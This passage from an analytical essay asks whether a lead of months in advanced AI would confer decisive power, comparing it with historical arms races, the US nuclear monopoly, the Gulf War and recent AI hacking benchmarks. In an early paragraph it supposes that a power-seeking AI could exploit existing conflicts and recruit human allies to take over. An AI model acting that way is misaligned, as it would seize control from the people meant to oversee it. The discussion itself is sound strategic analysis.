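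Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to preserve something closer to the existing balance of power, because competitors would have time to catch up and developers would probably license their systems to others.

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru suggest that size and coalitions may not be reliable protection. Cortés, and later Pizarro, each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Members of the reading group objected that European diseases killed many defenders and that many local people joined the Spanish side. Kokotajlo replied that an AI seeking power could also use existing conflicts and recruit human allies. Rivals who could jointly stop a leader may prefer to join it, especially if they underestimate what will happen to them afterwards.

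### A 1939 army in 1910

Kokotajlo's comparison assumes that the Germany of 1939 could have fought effectively in 1910. One critic objected that its army would soon stop moving because Germany depended on foreign trade and lacked the fuel and munitions for a long war. Conquering more of Europe would not have solved the problem, since the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel or steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have taken western Europe before its economy collapsed, or would have rebuilt its economy within a year or two and then won.

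We can't know how a hypothetical war would have ended, but the objection applies more strongly to AI companies than to countries. A country 30 years ahead would at least have its own factories. An aircraft maker sent back 30 years would lack the alloys, engines and electronics that other firms make. Similarly, an AI company could be far ahead in software and still depend on chips, power and machine tools no better than anyone else's.

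### Lags in earlier races

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table of races between countries to develop strategic technologies, such as nuclear bombs, satellites and long-range missiles. The table in this section gives dates for several such races and adds two naval ones.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-going ironclad warship launched | France, November 1859 | Britain, December 1860 | 13 months |
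| All-big-gun battleship in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 months |
| Atomic bomb tested | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb tested | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| Intercontinental missile tested at long range | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
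| Satellite launched | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

The lags run from 4 months to just over 4 years, so Kokotajlo was right that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. None of these leaders went on to dominate its rival. This is consistent with his view, because technology was advancing at its ordinary pace, and at that pace he would have required a lead of about 30 years.

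Naval races show that being first with a new type of weapon may be worth little. France built the first ocean-going ironclad, but Britain had more industry and launched a larger, faster one a year later. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, it made older battleships obsolete, including its own, and it had more of those than any other country.

Bostrom compares the length of the lag between projects with the length of the takeoff. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, a lag of a few months would let one project finish the takeoff before the next started it. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would go through it together. Gan's main case has a takeoff of about 18 months, so a six-month lag would fall between these extremes.

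### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that American officials and scientists were obsessed with how long this would last. Some also wanted to exploit the monopoly while they had it. One option was to build up the arsenal and then threaten a nuclear attack, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* reports that the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war because he thought the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb and that war would then be inevitable.

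It is unclear whether such a war would have succeeded. As late as 1948 the United States probably had fewer than 100 bombs, and its bombers were slower than the new jet fighters. In Katja Grace's reading group, one participant thought the United States could have destroyed Soviet cities and replaced its bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and said it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

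The United States kept a nuclear advantage after it lost its monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 but had no practical way to deliver one to the United States until the mid-1950s, according to pimpale. The 49-month lag between the two countries' first tests therefore understates how long the United States could have attacked without massive retaliation. Even so, preventive war never got beyond planning exercises. President Eisenhower objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

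The American lead also helped the Soviet Union, which could not have built a bomb so quickly without stealing secrets from the American crash programme (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Germany had no serious bomb project during the war, although the programme's founders had believed they were racing Hitler. In the late 1950s American politicians made a similar mistake about a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist.

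The US nuclear monopoly is evidence that even a clear lead of several years in AI would not necessarily give the leader control over a rival. But it is weaker evidence about a leader willing to use its advantage, or one with a weapon that could disarm a rival without killing millions.

### The Gulf War and the speed of physical technology

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites the 1991 Gulf War as a case in which technology did seem decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had prepared its defences, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, puts the coalition's losses at 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including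 guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of months might be decisive.

The comparison depends on how fast AI speeds up physical technology, such as materials, batteries and robots. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, treats this as the main disagreement about what AI will do. On the fastest view she describes, superhuman AI would produce centuries of technological progress within months or less. On a slower view, the same progress would take years because AI would first have to automate the physical production of chips and machines. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly. The table applies different speeds to Aschenbrenner's example.

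| Speed of physical technology | What a 6-month lead is worth | Lead needed to match the Gulf War |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 20–30 years |
| 10 times faster | 5 years | 2–3 years |
| 50 times faster | 25 years | 5–7 months |
| 100 times faster | 50 years | 2–4 months |

If AI sped up weapons development tenfold, roughly what Aschenbrenner's "century in a decade" implies, a six-month lead would equal about five years of normal progress, far less than the coalition's lead. Six months would match that lead only if the speedup were about fifty-fold. Current measurements of AI progress can't show whether that will happen, because they cover software rather than weapons development.

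Besides better technology, the coalition had weapons already built and people trained to use them, and it bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war. Iraq could not strike American factories or cities. The coalition aimed to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

Afghanistan shows how much harder it is to control a country than to defeat its army. In 2001 the United States drove the Taliban from power in about two months, against fighters whose main weapons dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s. Twenty years later the Taliban retook the country. A decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense would require lasting control.

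### What Mythos Preview gained by being first

There has already been a small test of the value of crossing a capability threshold first. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first result.

GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the Mythos Preview launch. Anthropic was alone with this ability for at most about two months, counting from when its staff first had Mythos Preview, and perhaps for much less, since OpenAI's staff presumably also had their model before its release. Kimi K3, which also completed the attack once, came out a hundred days after the launch.

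When one model is the first to complete an attack, a small difference in ability can look large. The attack has 32 steps. If the steps were independent, a model that succeeded at 90 percent of them would complete the whole attack 3 percent of the time, and one that succeeded at 95 percent would complete it 19 percent of the time. In ten attempts, the weaker model would have a 29 percent chance of finishing at least once, and the stronger model 88 percent. Observers would probably credit the stronger model with crossing a threshold, although its success rate at each step was only five percentage points higher.

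The value of those weeks depends on how Anthropic used them. An attacker who broke into real networks could leave backdoors that would remain useful after rivals caught up. A defender could fix weaknesses before anyone else could exploit them. A company that only sold access would have had a better product for a few weeks. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic gained lasting power over OpenAI. A simulation also can't show how well the model would do against defenders who notice an attack and respond.

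Leads at other thresholds lasted longer. In the government institutes' tests, the best American models often used Chrome flaws to run their own code, but Kimi K3 still couldn't do this with any of the flaws. A government could therefore gain much more from a six-month lead in one kind of hacking than in another. But the Chrome flaws were already known, so a defender could remove them by updating the browser, without any advanced AI.

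### What a lag in months leaves out

A lag compares the abilities of two models, but power also depends on how many copies each side can run. thezvi says in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most work, the amount of it a country can run will matter as much as the size of its labour force does today. If the leader's model does a job twice as fast as the follower's, but the follower has the chips to run three times as many copies, the follower gets 50 percent more work done. Extra copies don't help with a job that the follower's model can't do at all, so the number of copies matters most in the wider economy and least in developing a single difficult weapon.

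For now, the United States can probably run more copies of an AI model than China can. If it has five times China's compute, as the AI Futures Project assumes, it could run five times as many copies of an equally efficient model. It would keep this advantage even if Chinese models matched American ones in quality.

A better model also has no effect until people use it. Suppose the leader's AI makes its users 50 percent more productive and the follower's makes its users 30 percent more productive. If 10 percent of the leader's workers and 40 percent of the follower's use their own country's AI, output rises by 5 percent in the leading country and 12 percent in the other. Armed forces face the same problem, since they have to fit a new weapon into existing units and it may fail in the field. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, treats a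 state's ability to understand and adapt to changing conditions as a separate influence on its power, alongside military force and resources.

Production can take longer than the lead. Suppose the leader's AI designs a new weapon, the follower's AI designs the same weapon six months later, and the leader needs 18 months to test and build enough of them. The follower starts building a year before the leader finishes. With equally good factories, the leader has the weapon alone for six months. If the follower can test and build its weapons in ten months, it finishes two months before the leader.

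This matters because China may be better at building. Aschenbrenner, who wants America to win, notes that in a decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. AI could eventually speed up construction and experiments. But an essay for the Lowy Institute questions whether AI will solve manufacturing, as some people in Silicon Valley expect. Even if AI is brilliant at design, testing some materials and building some machines will still take time.

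Defence may need much less ability than attack, especially for a country with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could find hidden submarines, sabotage missiles with tiny drones and shoot down whatever a rival still managed to launch. The leader would need these methods to work almost perfectly the first time. If a rival had 100 nuclear launchers and the leader had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there would still be about a 63% chance that at least one survived.

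| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In a real first strike, failures would be correlated, because one mistaken assumption could save many launchers at once. The leader also can't test such a strike on its target. Two analysts interviewed by the podcast host Rodriguez think this makes near-certain success extremely hard to achieve, even with advanced AI. They also think a 95 percent effective strike would not change the stakes. They consider a cyberattack on the links between a country's leaders and its weapons the most plausible way to block retaliation.

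A rival may also act before the leader can use its advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that China might consider attacking American data centres if it expected America to reach superintelligence three months earlier. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage should therefore expect a race for it to increase the risk of war between great powers. A rival has more reason to strike first if it is convinced by the leader's claim that a few months will be decisive. Data centres are still vulnerable to sabotage and missiles, so the leader would have to avoid or survive such attacks until it could use its lead.
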